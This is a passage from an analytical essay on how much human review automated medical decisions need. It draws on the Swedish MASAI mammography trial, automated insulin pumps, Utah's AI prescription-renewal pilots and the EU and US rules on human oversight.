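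People may not combine the AI's prediction with their own judgment well, though. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, ran an online fact-checking experiment and found that the best policy let the AI decide when it was confident and gave people the other cases along with the AI's prediction. But showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases. People gave it too little weight, mainly because they overestimated their own knowledge, and they made less effort when the AI was confident. Results from online fact-checking may not apply to medicine, but the radiologists in Rajpurkar's study also gave the AI too little weight.

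### The Swedish mammography trial

The MASAI trial, the first randomised trial of AI in breast cancer screening, divided cases more cautiously. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to this standard reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious spots, but radiologists were supposed to look at the images before displaying the marks.

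Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report the workload and the cancers found at screening in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results, after two years of follow-up, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The news site ecancer (2026) gives the underlying counts in *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*.

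| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |

With AI support, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found a larger share of the cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. The rate of cancers diagnosed between screenings was 12% lower, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. The trial met its main aim of showing that AI support would not raise this rate by more than 20%.

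The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% needs careful interpretation. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings. The AI group therefore had 65 more diagnosed cancers in total, although two large random groups should have had about the same number. AI support may have found cancers that standard reading would have caught at a later screening, which is useful, but it may also have found some that would never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues report that most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, and that the least aggressive kind of pre-invasive cancer did not increase. But among invasive cancers, the lowest grade increased most, from 67 to 100. Later screening rounds should help to distinguish the two explanations.

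The trial also can't separate the effect of dividing the cases from the effect of marking suspicious spots. Having fewer people look at most images is unlikely to find more cancers by itself, so the marks and the visible scores probably account for the improvement. The researchers showed radiologists the scores so that they would look harder at high-risk images and worry less about low-risk ones.

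Radiologists often overruled the software. It flagged 1.2% of mammograms as extra-high risk, and radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of them. When a software failure left 342 mammograms without an analysis, these went through standard reading, a sensible default for any system of this kind.

By the causal test, people were in the loop for every woman in the trial, because at least one radiologist always looked at her images. The AI decided how many radiologists would look. Jessie Gommers, the first author of the final paper, said the results do not support replacing radiologists. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, many Swedish regions have already started using AI-supported screening.

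This was a trial of diagnosis, and its percentages do not transfer to treatment. A mammogram poses one main question, and biopsies and two years of follow-up usually answer it, whereas a treatment plan rarely gets such a clear verdict. (The review *Augmentation or erosion?* also treats reading images separately from open-ended reasoning about diagnosis and management.)

Hospitals could also use a score to set how much human review a treatment plan gets. One oncologist might approve a standard plan, while a tumour board discusses an unusual one. But a hospital would first need a score that predicts which plans are bad, and it would struggle to test that score without knowing the best plan for each patient. This approach is easier to apply to parts of treatment with a checkable answer, such as calculating a dose.

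### Confident errors and unfamiliar cases

When a machine alone decides the cases it rates with high confidence, nobody reviews the ones it gets wrong. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* reports that the AI gave the lowest possible risk score to 26 cancers in a Norwegian sample of 1,254 breast cancers. Radiologists had not caught most of these either, since 23 were found only between screenings.

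A larger Norwegian study, *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study*, estimated what would happen if nobody read the low-scoring images. Among 99,489 women, leaving images with scores of 1 to 5 unread would have cut the reading by 55.4% and missed 15 of the 688 cancers that radiologists had found. Raising the cutoff to 7 would have cut the reading by 70.8% and missed 21 of those cancers.

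Whether that is acceptable depends on *L* and *c*. If each image gets two one-minute readings, radiologists spend about 123 hours on images with scores of 1 to 5 for every cancer they find there. At $200 an hour, that costs about $25,000. Ignoring the harm from false alarms, reading these images is worthwhile if missing one of the cancers does more than $25,000 of harm. For scores of 6 and 7, the cost is about $17,000 per cancer. The Swedish trial compromised on one reading, which halves the radiologists' time without leaving any image unread.

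An AI's confidence can be least informative in the cases where a person would be most useful. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) paired 23 expert quiz players with 16 AI agents. When a player and an AI disagreed, the AI's stated confidence was little better than chance at indicating which of them was right. The teams still did better than either people or AI alone, partly because the players could see the disagreement. If a process never shows people the cases where the AI is confident, they can't know when they would have disagreed with it.

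A machine can also give a confident score to a case unlike any in its training data. Suppose a company splits each of its $50 shares into two worth $25. A program without data on the split may treat the lower price as a 50% loss in value and confidently rate the share an excellent purchase. The trader can't rely on that confidence, because the calculation starts from a false assumption.

Moving a system to a new place can also make its scores misleading. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google's mammography AI ran at 12 British screening sites, without affecting patients' care, the cases differed enough from the earlier data that its threshold needed resetting. In the Swedish trial, the software was supposed to put about a tenth of mammograms in the highest group, but put only 7.2% there. Updates can change the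 scores too. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that an older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening and a newer one to 93.5%, so a clinic that kept its threshold after the update would send a different set of women to a second reader.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer the best one when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of case. That helps with errors that differ between known classes, but not with a case that belongs to none of them. Cheng and Cheng (2026), in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, list several triggers for involving a person, including low confidence, a large potential impact and a case outside the known range. The rule above already covers confidence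 and impact, through *m* and *L*. The third trigger has to work separately, because it concerns whether anyone should believe the machine's value of *m*. (Utah's scheme for automated prescription renewals has escalation rules too.)

The best protection against confident errors is probably for people to check a random sample of the cases the machine would decide alone. If they check 120 and find no errors, the true error rate is probably below 2.5%, the threshold in the treatment example. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 checks. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) presents a more formal version of this idea, which uses experts' evaluations to automate as many cases as possible while keeping the error rate of the released answers under a set limit. The sample becomes impractically large when errors are rare. In the Norwegian data, radiologists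 had found cancer in only about one in 3,700 low-scoring mammograms.

### Tired reviewers and long queues

Dividing cases by difficulty also changes the work left for people. A radiologist who reads only suspicious images may gradually forget how much healthy breasts vary, and so raise more false alarms. But if people miss fewer things when those things are common, as in the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, concentrating the hard cases should help them catch more cancers. The Swedish trial doesn't settle which effect is stronger, because its radiologists also read low-risk images. Giving everyone a random sample of the routine cases that the machine classified with confidence seems a sensible precaution that would add little work.

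Hard cases also take longer, so sending routine cases to the machine saves a smaller share of time than of cases. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, estimated that replacing one of the two readers of every Norwegian screening mammogram with AI would save 3.3 person-years of work a year. This is only 4.5% of the work of radiologists at the country's breast centres, who spend most of their time on other tasks. If the share of women recalled for further tests rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the additional assessments would take 4.6 person-years, more than the time saved. That scenario is pessimistic, since the share rose only from 1.9% to 2.1% in the Swedish trial.

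A small increase in the share of cases passed to people can overwhelm a team that was coping well. Suppose a program receives 5,000 cases a day and passes 3% of them to four doctors, who need ten minutes for each. Those 150 cases take 25 hours, and the doctors have 28 hours a day between them. If the share rises to 4%, the cases take about 33 hours, and the backlog grows by about 32 cases a day. After ten working days, more than 300 cases are waiting, even though the program still handles 96% of cases without help.

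The theory often leaves out this problem. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) says its model does not cover limits on experts' availability or changes in how they behave. In the simple rule, a backlog raises *c*, because each new case also delays those behind it. If *c* rises from $50 to $200 in the treatment example, the threshold rises from 2.5% to 4%, and more cases should stay with the machine. That may be the cheapest choice, but it reduces human review just when something unusual may be causing the extra escalations.

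Trading escalations also tend to arrive together, because a market shock can trigger them in every program in the same minute, when a trader's delay is most expensive. A trading firm can set its programs to stop placing new orders if nobody answers, since it can usually tolerate missing a trade. A hospital has no equally safe default, because leaving a patient on the old treatment, or on none, is also a treatment decision.

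## Treatments carried out by machines: insulin and prescription renewals

Someone with type 1 diabetes needs insulin day and night, so an insulin pump can't stop and wait for a person whenever it lacks information. Too little insulin for several hours can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, and too much can leave the patient unconscious. An automated pump therefore changes the dose without anyone's approval, and returns to a preset dose if it loses its data. Renewing a prescription is less urgent, so a doctor has time to check it. Utah is testing whether software can take over renewals in stages, with doctors approving every renewal at first and checking only a sample later.

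### From glucose reading to dose

A sensor under the skin measures glucose every five minutes and sends the result to the pump. Control-IQ, the software for a pump from the American company Tandem, then predicts the glucose level half an hour ahead. If the predicted level is between 112.5 and 160 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), the pump keeps to the patient's preset background rate. It gives less insulin if the predicted level is lower and more if it is higher, and stops the background supply if the predicted level is below 70. If the predicted level is above 180, the pump can also add a correction dose, but at most once an hour.

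Suppose the software expects 200 mg/dL and aims for 110, and one unit of insulin lowers this patient's glucose by 45. A full correction would be

(200 − 110) / 45 = 2 units

The software gives only 60% of this, or 1.2 units. The caution makes sense because insulin keeps working for hours and nobody can remove it. The patient can pause the pump, but this doesn't undo doses already delivered, just as a trading firm's kill switch doesn't undo trades already made.

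If the pump receives no readings for about 20 minutes, it stops adjusting the dose and goes back to the preset background rate. Alarms warn the patient of low glucose, a lost signal or a blocked tube. The patient can also turn off the automation and set the doses by hand.

The patient still has to take part at meals, because food usually raises glucose faster than the insulin can lower it. The patient estimates the carbohydrates in a meal, the pump calculates a dose, and the patient confirms it. By the causal test, the patient is in the loop for mealtime doses and on the loop for the rest. The doctor provides advance supervision by working with the patient to set the background rate and the other numbers the software uses, and reviews past readings with them at appointments.

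To approve every insulin adjustment, a patient would have to answer up to 288 requests a day, including 96 during an eight-hour night. The patient is on the loop at night only if an alarm wakes them.

### Results with patients, and two recalls

*Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2019) assigned 112 people to the closed-loop system Control-IQ and 56 to a pump and sensor without it. The share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ and stayed at 59% in the other group. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day. Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low glucose, and one person using Control-IQ had ketoacidosis.

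Newer evidence covers type 2 diabetes, which is far more common. In *A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes*, Kudva and colleagues (2025) followed 319 adults who used insulin. After 13 weeks, time in the same range had risen from 48% to 64% for patients on automated delivery, and from 51% to 52% for those who kept their usual insulin method. Both groups wore sensors, so the improvement didn't come merely from seeing the readings.

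These trials are stronger evidence than the studies of Watson for Oncology because they measured the patients' glucose rather than whether doctors would have chosen the same doses. Insulin is unusually easy to test this way, since the sensor shows within hours whether a dose was about right. But a trial with 112 people on the system can easily miss a rare failure.

In 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced a recall of an iPhone app for Tandem's pump because of one such failure, which had little to do with choosing doses. The app kept crashing and restarting, and the constant Bluetooth communication drained the pump's battery, so the pump could shut down sooner than the patient expected. By mid-April there were 224 reports of injuries and none of deaths. A pump that has shut down can't deliver even the preset background rate, so the patient has to notice the battery warning.

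In November 2025 Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors gave false low glucose readings. It had received 736 reports of serious harm worldwide and seven reports of deaths that might be connected with the problem. Many people use these sensors without an automated pump, so the figures don't measure the risk of automation. But a pump that acts on a false low reading will cut the insulin of a patient who may need more, and a patient who looks at the same reading will think the pump is right. A finger-prick test can reveal the error because it doesn't depend on the sensor.

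### Utah's plan for renewing prescriptions

Doctronic, a company with a health chatbot, wants its software to renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* suspends some state rules for a year so that the company can try this. Although the document is titled a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025. The service opened in January 2026.

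The software can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if the drug is on a list of about 190, most of them for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure and depression. It cannot start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The software then looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, and asks the patient about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent illnesses. It either approves the renewal or sends the case to a doctor.

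The agreement has three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews every decision afterwards. From then on, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month. Doctors are therefore in the loop only in the first phase and supervise after the fact in the other two. The agreement also requires a quarterly analysis of escalated cases.

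After-the-fact review is more useful for prescription renewals than for stock trading. If a doctor finds a bad 90-day renewal on the second day, the patient still has most of the tablets, and the doctor can call and tell the patient to stop taking them. The same review a month later would help much less. The agreement does not set a deadline for the review, though the state has since said that it should happen soon after the software issues the prescription.

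Sources differ on what the number 250 counts. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, reported it as 250 patients, as the agreement does. Fortune (2026) reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each medication category, and Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported 250 prescriptions in each drug class.

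The rule for advancing the pilot has changed. The original threshold was 250 patients across all drugs, though the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's later *Frequently Asked Questions* gives it as 250 prescriptions. According to the same document, each group of medicines now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group have been filled and the state has approved the move.

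### Legion's thresholds and Nolla's first prescriptions

Utah has made similar agreements with other companies. Legion Health's software renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as common antidepressants, but not for antipsychotics or benzodiazepines. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion Health's agreement requires that the rate at which doctors agree with the software exceed 98% for the first 250 requests and 99% for the next 1,000. Doctronic's agreement requires the company to measure how often doctors agree with its software but sets no minimum.

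Nolla Health's software goes further because it issues first prescriptions. It uses photographs of the patient's face and answers to set questions to choose from preapproved acne treatments. This decision is harder than a renewal because no doctor has already decided that the drug suits the patient. However, the treatments are creams and gels, and the software must turn away or escalate minors, pregnant patients and people with severe acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives the stages as prior approval for 100 patients, daily review afterwards for 500, and then weekly review of samples.

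| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software decides | Renewals of about 190 common drugs | Renewals of some psychiatric drugs | First prescriptions and refills for acne |
| Doctors approve first | 250 patients; now 250 prescriptions per drug group | 250 requests | 100 patients |
| Doctors review every case afterwards | 1,000 patients | 1,000 requests | 500 patients |
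| Later review | 5–10% a month | A random sample each month | A weekly sample |
| Agreement required | No number in the signed agreement | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95%, with no missed hard stops |
| Status in December 2026 | Last reported in phase one, in summer 2026; the first term ended in October | No reported move past phase one | Started in autumn 2026 with prior approval |

The threshold for Nolla comes from the state's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which also describes a stricter review than the article does. Under it, two doctors must approve each early prescription, and later samples cover at least 10% of cases a month. A "hard stop" is a fact, such as pregnancy, that must prevent the software from prescribing. The lower agreement threshold is reasonable because two good dermatologists may well choose different creams for the same patient, while a renewal is closer to a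 yes-or-no question.

None of the three pilots is known to have moved past its first phase as of December 2026. An extension of Doctronic's pilot beyond October would have required a new decision by the state. (Whether such software also counts as a medical device under federal law is a separate question.)

Legion's two thresholds work well together. The first, "more than 98%" of 250 requests, allows at most four disagreements. Software that doctors agree with 97% of the time would still have about a 13% chance of passing by luck. It would then have practically no chance of passing the second test, which allows nine disagreements in 1,000, because it would average 30. But doctors would find these disagreements only after any disputed renewals had gone to pharmacies.

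The thresholds also give every disagreement the same weight. Legion's software could renew one drug that puts a patient in hospital and still pass both tests, while a version that was slightly too cautious in a dozen cases would fail.

### Doctronic's first five months

In May 2026 the state published data from the pilot's first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first doctor to review a recommended renewal agreed in 91% of cases. If that doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. Overall, one or the other approved 97% of the recommended renewals.

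| What happened | Out of 100 requests |
|---|---|
| Software recommended renewal, and the first doctor agreed | 66 |
| First doctor wanted more information, and the second approved | 4 |
| Neither doctor approved | 2 |
| Software escalated, and the doctor agreed | 19 |
| Software escalated, and the doctor thought it too cautious | 9 |

The rise from 91% to 97% has the same weakness as the one in the Manipal study of Watson for Oncology, because the second doctor saw only the disagreements. The second doctor approved only about two-thirds of the renewals that the first doctors had held back. If the first doctors had hesitated at random, that share should have been about 91%, as for any other renewals. The sample was small, but the difference weakly suggests that the first doctors had good reasons and that a doctor's request for more information is worth taking seriously. According to TechTarget's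 *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, some of those requests were for confirmatory laboratory results.

State officials told the medical board that doctors agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other, according to slides titled State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*. That is about as much agreement as anyone could expect. But the doctors worked for Doctronic, and they judged each renewal from the information the software had gathered. If a patient didn't know that their kidneys had got worse, the software and both doctors could agree on a bad renewal. (Agreement is a poor measure of accuracy for other reasons too, as the Watson studies showed.)

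The missing information matters most for the patients the pilot is meant to serve. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares a full medical record with Surescripts, which mainly shows the drugs a patient has received. The full record may also contain blood tests, blood pressure readings and a note that a specialist stopped the drug last month. The memo acknowledges that such data are most informative in long-term illness. Yet it recommends only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video visit, and that the company record why any patients decline.

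The state counters that ordinary renewals are often no better informed. A doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests without checking recent tests, and Utah pharmacists can already refill many drugs in an emergency without asking the prescriber. By one estimate in the memo, about 22% of adults in Utah have no regular source of primary care, so requiring a full record could exclude some of the people who most need an easier way to renew.

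That comparison is fair, but the memo is less convincing in its claim that the drug list excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. The list includes metformin, for which the same memo describes kidney tests as relevant, and levothyroxine, whose dose doctors normally check with thyroid tests. The memo also calls for a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, and for extra questions about bleeding before any renewal of certain blood thinners. These safeguards are sensible, and they show that the list alone was not enough. The state has since removed flecainide and butalbital from the list.

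### The medical board's call for suspension

In a letter of 20 April signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the service was running. It argued that a renewal is a chance to adjust a dose, look for side effects and check that the drug still works, and that patients who skip these checks may stay on a poor treatment for months or years.

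The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Its main reason was that a doctor still reviewed every renewal, so patients were receiving the normal standard of care. It also wrote that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if the software missed its safety benchmarks.

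The reply dealt well with the risk in April, but it applies only to the first phase, and the board's objection is mostly about what happens afterwards. Suspending the first phase would have protected few patients and stopped the collection of data that might settle the argument, so the state was probably right to continue. Its position would have been stronger if it had consulted the board before launching the pilot. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

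Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch. The company's main evidence was its own study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the software's first diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81% of cases. Diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether a patient should stay on a blood pressure drug. The first phase is still a fairly safe way to collect the missing data, as long as the doctors who approve the renewals actually review them.

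In June the American College of Physicians (2026) asked the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independent evidence of safety. It pointed out that agreement rates alone don't establish safety and that doctors may trust the software too much. The move to autonomous renewals is a more useful place to set a limit than the first phase. The state had started an independent evaluation, though the state's early safety information came largely from the company.

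That information was reassuring but limited. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident after about three months, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The company rated the risk from the disagreements between software and doctors as ranging from none to "minor-to-moderate." Outside testers who tried to misuse the software found possible vulnerabilities, but the state considered them unlikely to harm ordinary users.

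### How much a clean record proves

Suppose doctors review *n* renewals and find no serious errors. If the software makes a serious error with probability *p* each time, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest error rate that remains plausible, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* is about 3/*n*

| Cases reviewed without a serious error | Error rate that remains possible | Errors in 10,000 cases at that rate |
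|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla, first stage) | 3.0% | 300 |
| 250 (Doctronic and Legion, first phase) | 1.2% | 120 |
| 500 (Nolla, second stage) | 0.6% | 60 |
| 1,000 (Doctronic and Legion, second phase) | 0.3% | 30 |

The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but 250 clean cases would not be enough to distinguish excellent software from software that seriously harms one patient in 100. Nolla can justify its small first stage because a serious error with an acne cream is unlikely and usually reversible, but 250 cases would be too few for blood thinners.

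This is why counting by drug group is an improvement. Under the old rule, 250 prescriptions spread over about 190 drugs averaged little more than one per drug. If 2% of the requests were for blood thinners, doctors would have reviewed five of those, and five cases without an error can't rule out an error rate as high as 45%. With 250 error-free cases in each group, that limit falls to 1.2%. The agreement's drug list uses at least nine classes, so if the groups follow those classes, doctors will approve at least 2,250 prescriptions before the last group advances. Within a group, a rarely prescribed drug could still go almost untested.

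The calculation assumes that the reviewing doctors notice every serious error. If they catch only 60%, like the doctor in the earlier example, finding none in 250 cases is consistent with a true rate of 2%. They might catch even fewer if the problem lies in a medical record that nobody opened.

It also assumes that the software stays the same. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where doctors found it too cautious. Approving more of these borderline cases could let more errors through. An EU trading firm would have to test an algorithm again after a material change. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, raised a similar worry about vendors changing a tool after its adoption without the same scrutiny. The safest course would be to restart the count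 for the kinds of case that a change affects.

### What a 5% sample misses

In the last phase, doctors no longer see most renewals. Suppose the software handles 10,000 in a month and makes serious errors in ten. A random 5% sample contains 500 renewals, and each error has a 95% chance of not being among them. The chance that the sample misses all ten is

0.95¹⁰ = 60%

With a 10% sample, the chance of finding no errors in a month is 35%. If the doctors notice only 60% of the errors they look at, they will find none in the 5% sample in about 74% of months.

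Sampling is better at finding a fault that persists. If the software makes ten such errors every month, there is about a 5% chance that the 5% samples miss all of them over six months. By then the software has made 60 errors, and doctors have looked at about three. Monthly sampling can show that the software needs fixing, but it protects very few of the patients whose renewals were wrong.

Doctors could find more errors with the same 500 reviews by concentrating on riskier drugs. Suppose 1,000 of the renewals are for such drugs and contain eight of the ten errors. If half of the reviews go to these 1,000, the chance of missing every error falls from 60% to about 9%. If all ten errors are instead among the other 9,000 renewals, the same split raises that chance to about 75%. It is therefore worth keeping part of the sample random, even when the riskier drugs seem obvious.

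### Patients and pharmacists as a check

Patients can ask for a human doctor at any point in Doctronic's process. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from AI and refer it to one of the company's doctors. Patients and pharmacists may have information that the software lacks. A patient may have felt dizzy since the last dose change, and a pharmacist may remember that the patient last week bought a strong painkiller that interacts with a blood thinner.

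The pharmacist is also well placed to stop an error, because the patient gets no tablets until the pharmacy dispenses them. By the causal test, a pharmacist is still in the loop for the treatment even when no doctor is in the loop for the renewal. After phase one, the pharmacist would often be the first health professional to look at the case.

If pharmacists questioned one in five of the serious errors, they would have about an 11% chance of missing all ten in a month, compared with 60% for the 5% sample. They also see every renewal, so a sudden rise in questions about one drug could reveal a fault before the next monthly review. The agreement requires Doctronic to track how often patients and pharmacists escalate cases.

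The one-in-five figure is only an assumption. A pharmacist usually can't see the patient's latest kidney test, and may assume that someone else has checked it. Patients who came for a quick renewal have little reason to ask for a slower one, and those who feel well may not know that anything is wrong. A low escalation rate could therefore mean either that the software is working well or that nobody is looking closely.

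Escalation also helps only if a person responds in time. According to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*, Legion's software must escalate cases with signs of suicidal thoughts, mania or severe side effects, and urgent reviews are supposed to reach a clinician's queue within 24 business hours. That could be three eight-hour working days. A patient who has just reported suicidal thoughts needs help well before then, so the software should direct them to emergency care immediately.

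## What the law requires of the human, and who answers for errors

In Utah's pilots, a doctor must take part in every prescription decision at first, and later only has to supervise the software. Elsewhere, some laws require a person to take part in a decision, while others require that someone be able to oversee the system that makes it.

### Laws that require a person to take part

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing someone a loan. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

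Baum and Laux note that many lawyers read Article 22 as requiring a human in the loop. Guidelines from European data protection authorities require that person to have the authority and competence to change the decision. Under these guidelines, a bank could not comply by having an employee sign whatever the computer proposes, although a literal reading of the requirement would allow it.

The EU's highest court went further in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency had scored how likely a woman was to repay a loan, and a lender turned her down. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

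A company that sells treatment recommendations in Europe therefore can't be sure that a doctor's signature takes its software outside Article 22. If doctors followed the software almost every time, as the generalists in Mongolia followed Watson for Oncology, a court might treat the recommendation as the decision. But the SCHUFA case was about loans, and an oncologist who often chooses another treatment from the list does not draw strongly on the ranking. Article 22 hardly affects stock trading, because selling 200,000 shares is not a decision about a particular person.

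Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, health insurers may not let software deny, delay or change a patient's care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another qualified health professional may make that decision, after considering the patient's history and circumstances and the recommendation of the patient's own doctor. Insurers have more freedom to automate approvals, which makes sense because a wrongful approval mostly costs the insurer money rather than harming the patient.

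A signature alone would not protect patients much. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had used software to reject more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. By ProPublica's account, a doctor was in the loop for every refusal, but the reviews took about 100 hours in total, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each. California's requirement to consider the individual patient rules out 1.2-second reviews, but the state can hardly enforce it unless insurers record what the reviewer opened and for how long.

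### Laws that require a person to be able to oversee

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it. Another article requires the hospital or company that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

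Article 14 does not generally require anyone to approve individual decisions. An automated insulin pump could comply through its alarms and manual mode, without the patient approving each dose. The exception is identifying people remotely, for example by their faces, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Medical AI can be high-risk under the Act because it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body has to assess before sale. This category covers most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so it would include an adviser like Watson. Medical AI can also be high-risk because it serves a purpose on the Act's list, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency, deciding who is eligible for public healthcare, or pricing health insurance.

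Trading algorithms are not on that list, and the product safety laws that the Act refers to don't cover them. According to the law firm Linklaters, ESMA's view is that AI-based trading is not high-risk but may have to meet transparency rules if it interacts directly with people. Those rules would probably apply to a broker's chatbot that takes trading instructions in plain English.

The Act probably leaves trading out because it concentrates on health, safety and fundamental rights. The financial uses it lists, such as credit scoring, determine what a particular person can get. A faulty trading program mostly harms its owner and other investors, and the EU already had detailed rules for such programs.

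None of this binds hospitals yet. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### When a doctor's review exempts software

Under American law, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software depends partly on the doctor's role. In 2016 Congress exempted decision support software from the definition of a medical device if it meets all of four conditions. The FDA replaced its 2022 interpretation of the exemption in January 2026, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The current version, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is not binding, but it shows which products the agency intends to regulate.

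| Condition | An adviser like Watson for Oncology | Software that renews prescriptions alone |
|---|---|---|
| It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as continuous glucose readings | Met if it uses written reports and single test results, but not if it reads scans or raw genetic sequences | Probably met by Doctronic, but not by Nolla, whose software uses photographs of the patient's face |
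| It works with accepted medical information | Doubtful if the ranking reflects the opinions of one or two doctors | Probably met |
| It supports a health professional without replacing their judgement | Met by a ranked list | Not met, because the software decides |
| It lets the professional review the basis of each recommendation | Not met by the product IBM sold, though a better-documented one could meet it | Not met, because no professional reviews the renewal first |

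Two of the FDA's examples show how the fourth condition can decide whether a program is a device. One program ranks chemotherapy drugs by the results of clinical studies. The FDA does not consider it a device, because it shows the doctor the full study reports, how strong each study is, which studies best match the patient, and the warnings on the drugs' labels. Another program ranks depression treatments in much the same way, but the FDA considers it a device because it does not provide the full reports or identify the best-matching studies.

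Watson for Oncology would probably be a device under this test. It displayed articles, but they did not explain the ranking, as the Korean surgeon Taewoo Kang found when the software recommended a taxane. The FDA accepts an expert panel as a basis for recommendations if the maker describes it, so IBM might have met the fourth condition by disclosing that one or two doctors had trained the system on a few hundred cases, many of them invented. The second condition would still have been a problem, because the agency looks for information that the medical profession widely accepts.

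The test is based on disclosure, which is only loosely related to safety. Two programs could recommend the same wrong drug, and only the one without full references would need to satisfy the FDA. The exemption assumes that a doctor with enough time and training will use the references to catch the mistake. In the skin disease trial by Chanda and colleagues, a source that only seemed to support a wrong answer made physicians more likely to abandon a right one.

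Under the FDA's approach, software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the software's reasoning. In FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a public briefing, officials contrasted a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart problems with one that predicts a heart problem within 24 hours, which remains under FDA oversight. The agency's claim that urgency increases automation bias is plausible, but the guidance cites only one source for it, a 2004 aerospace conference paper.

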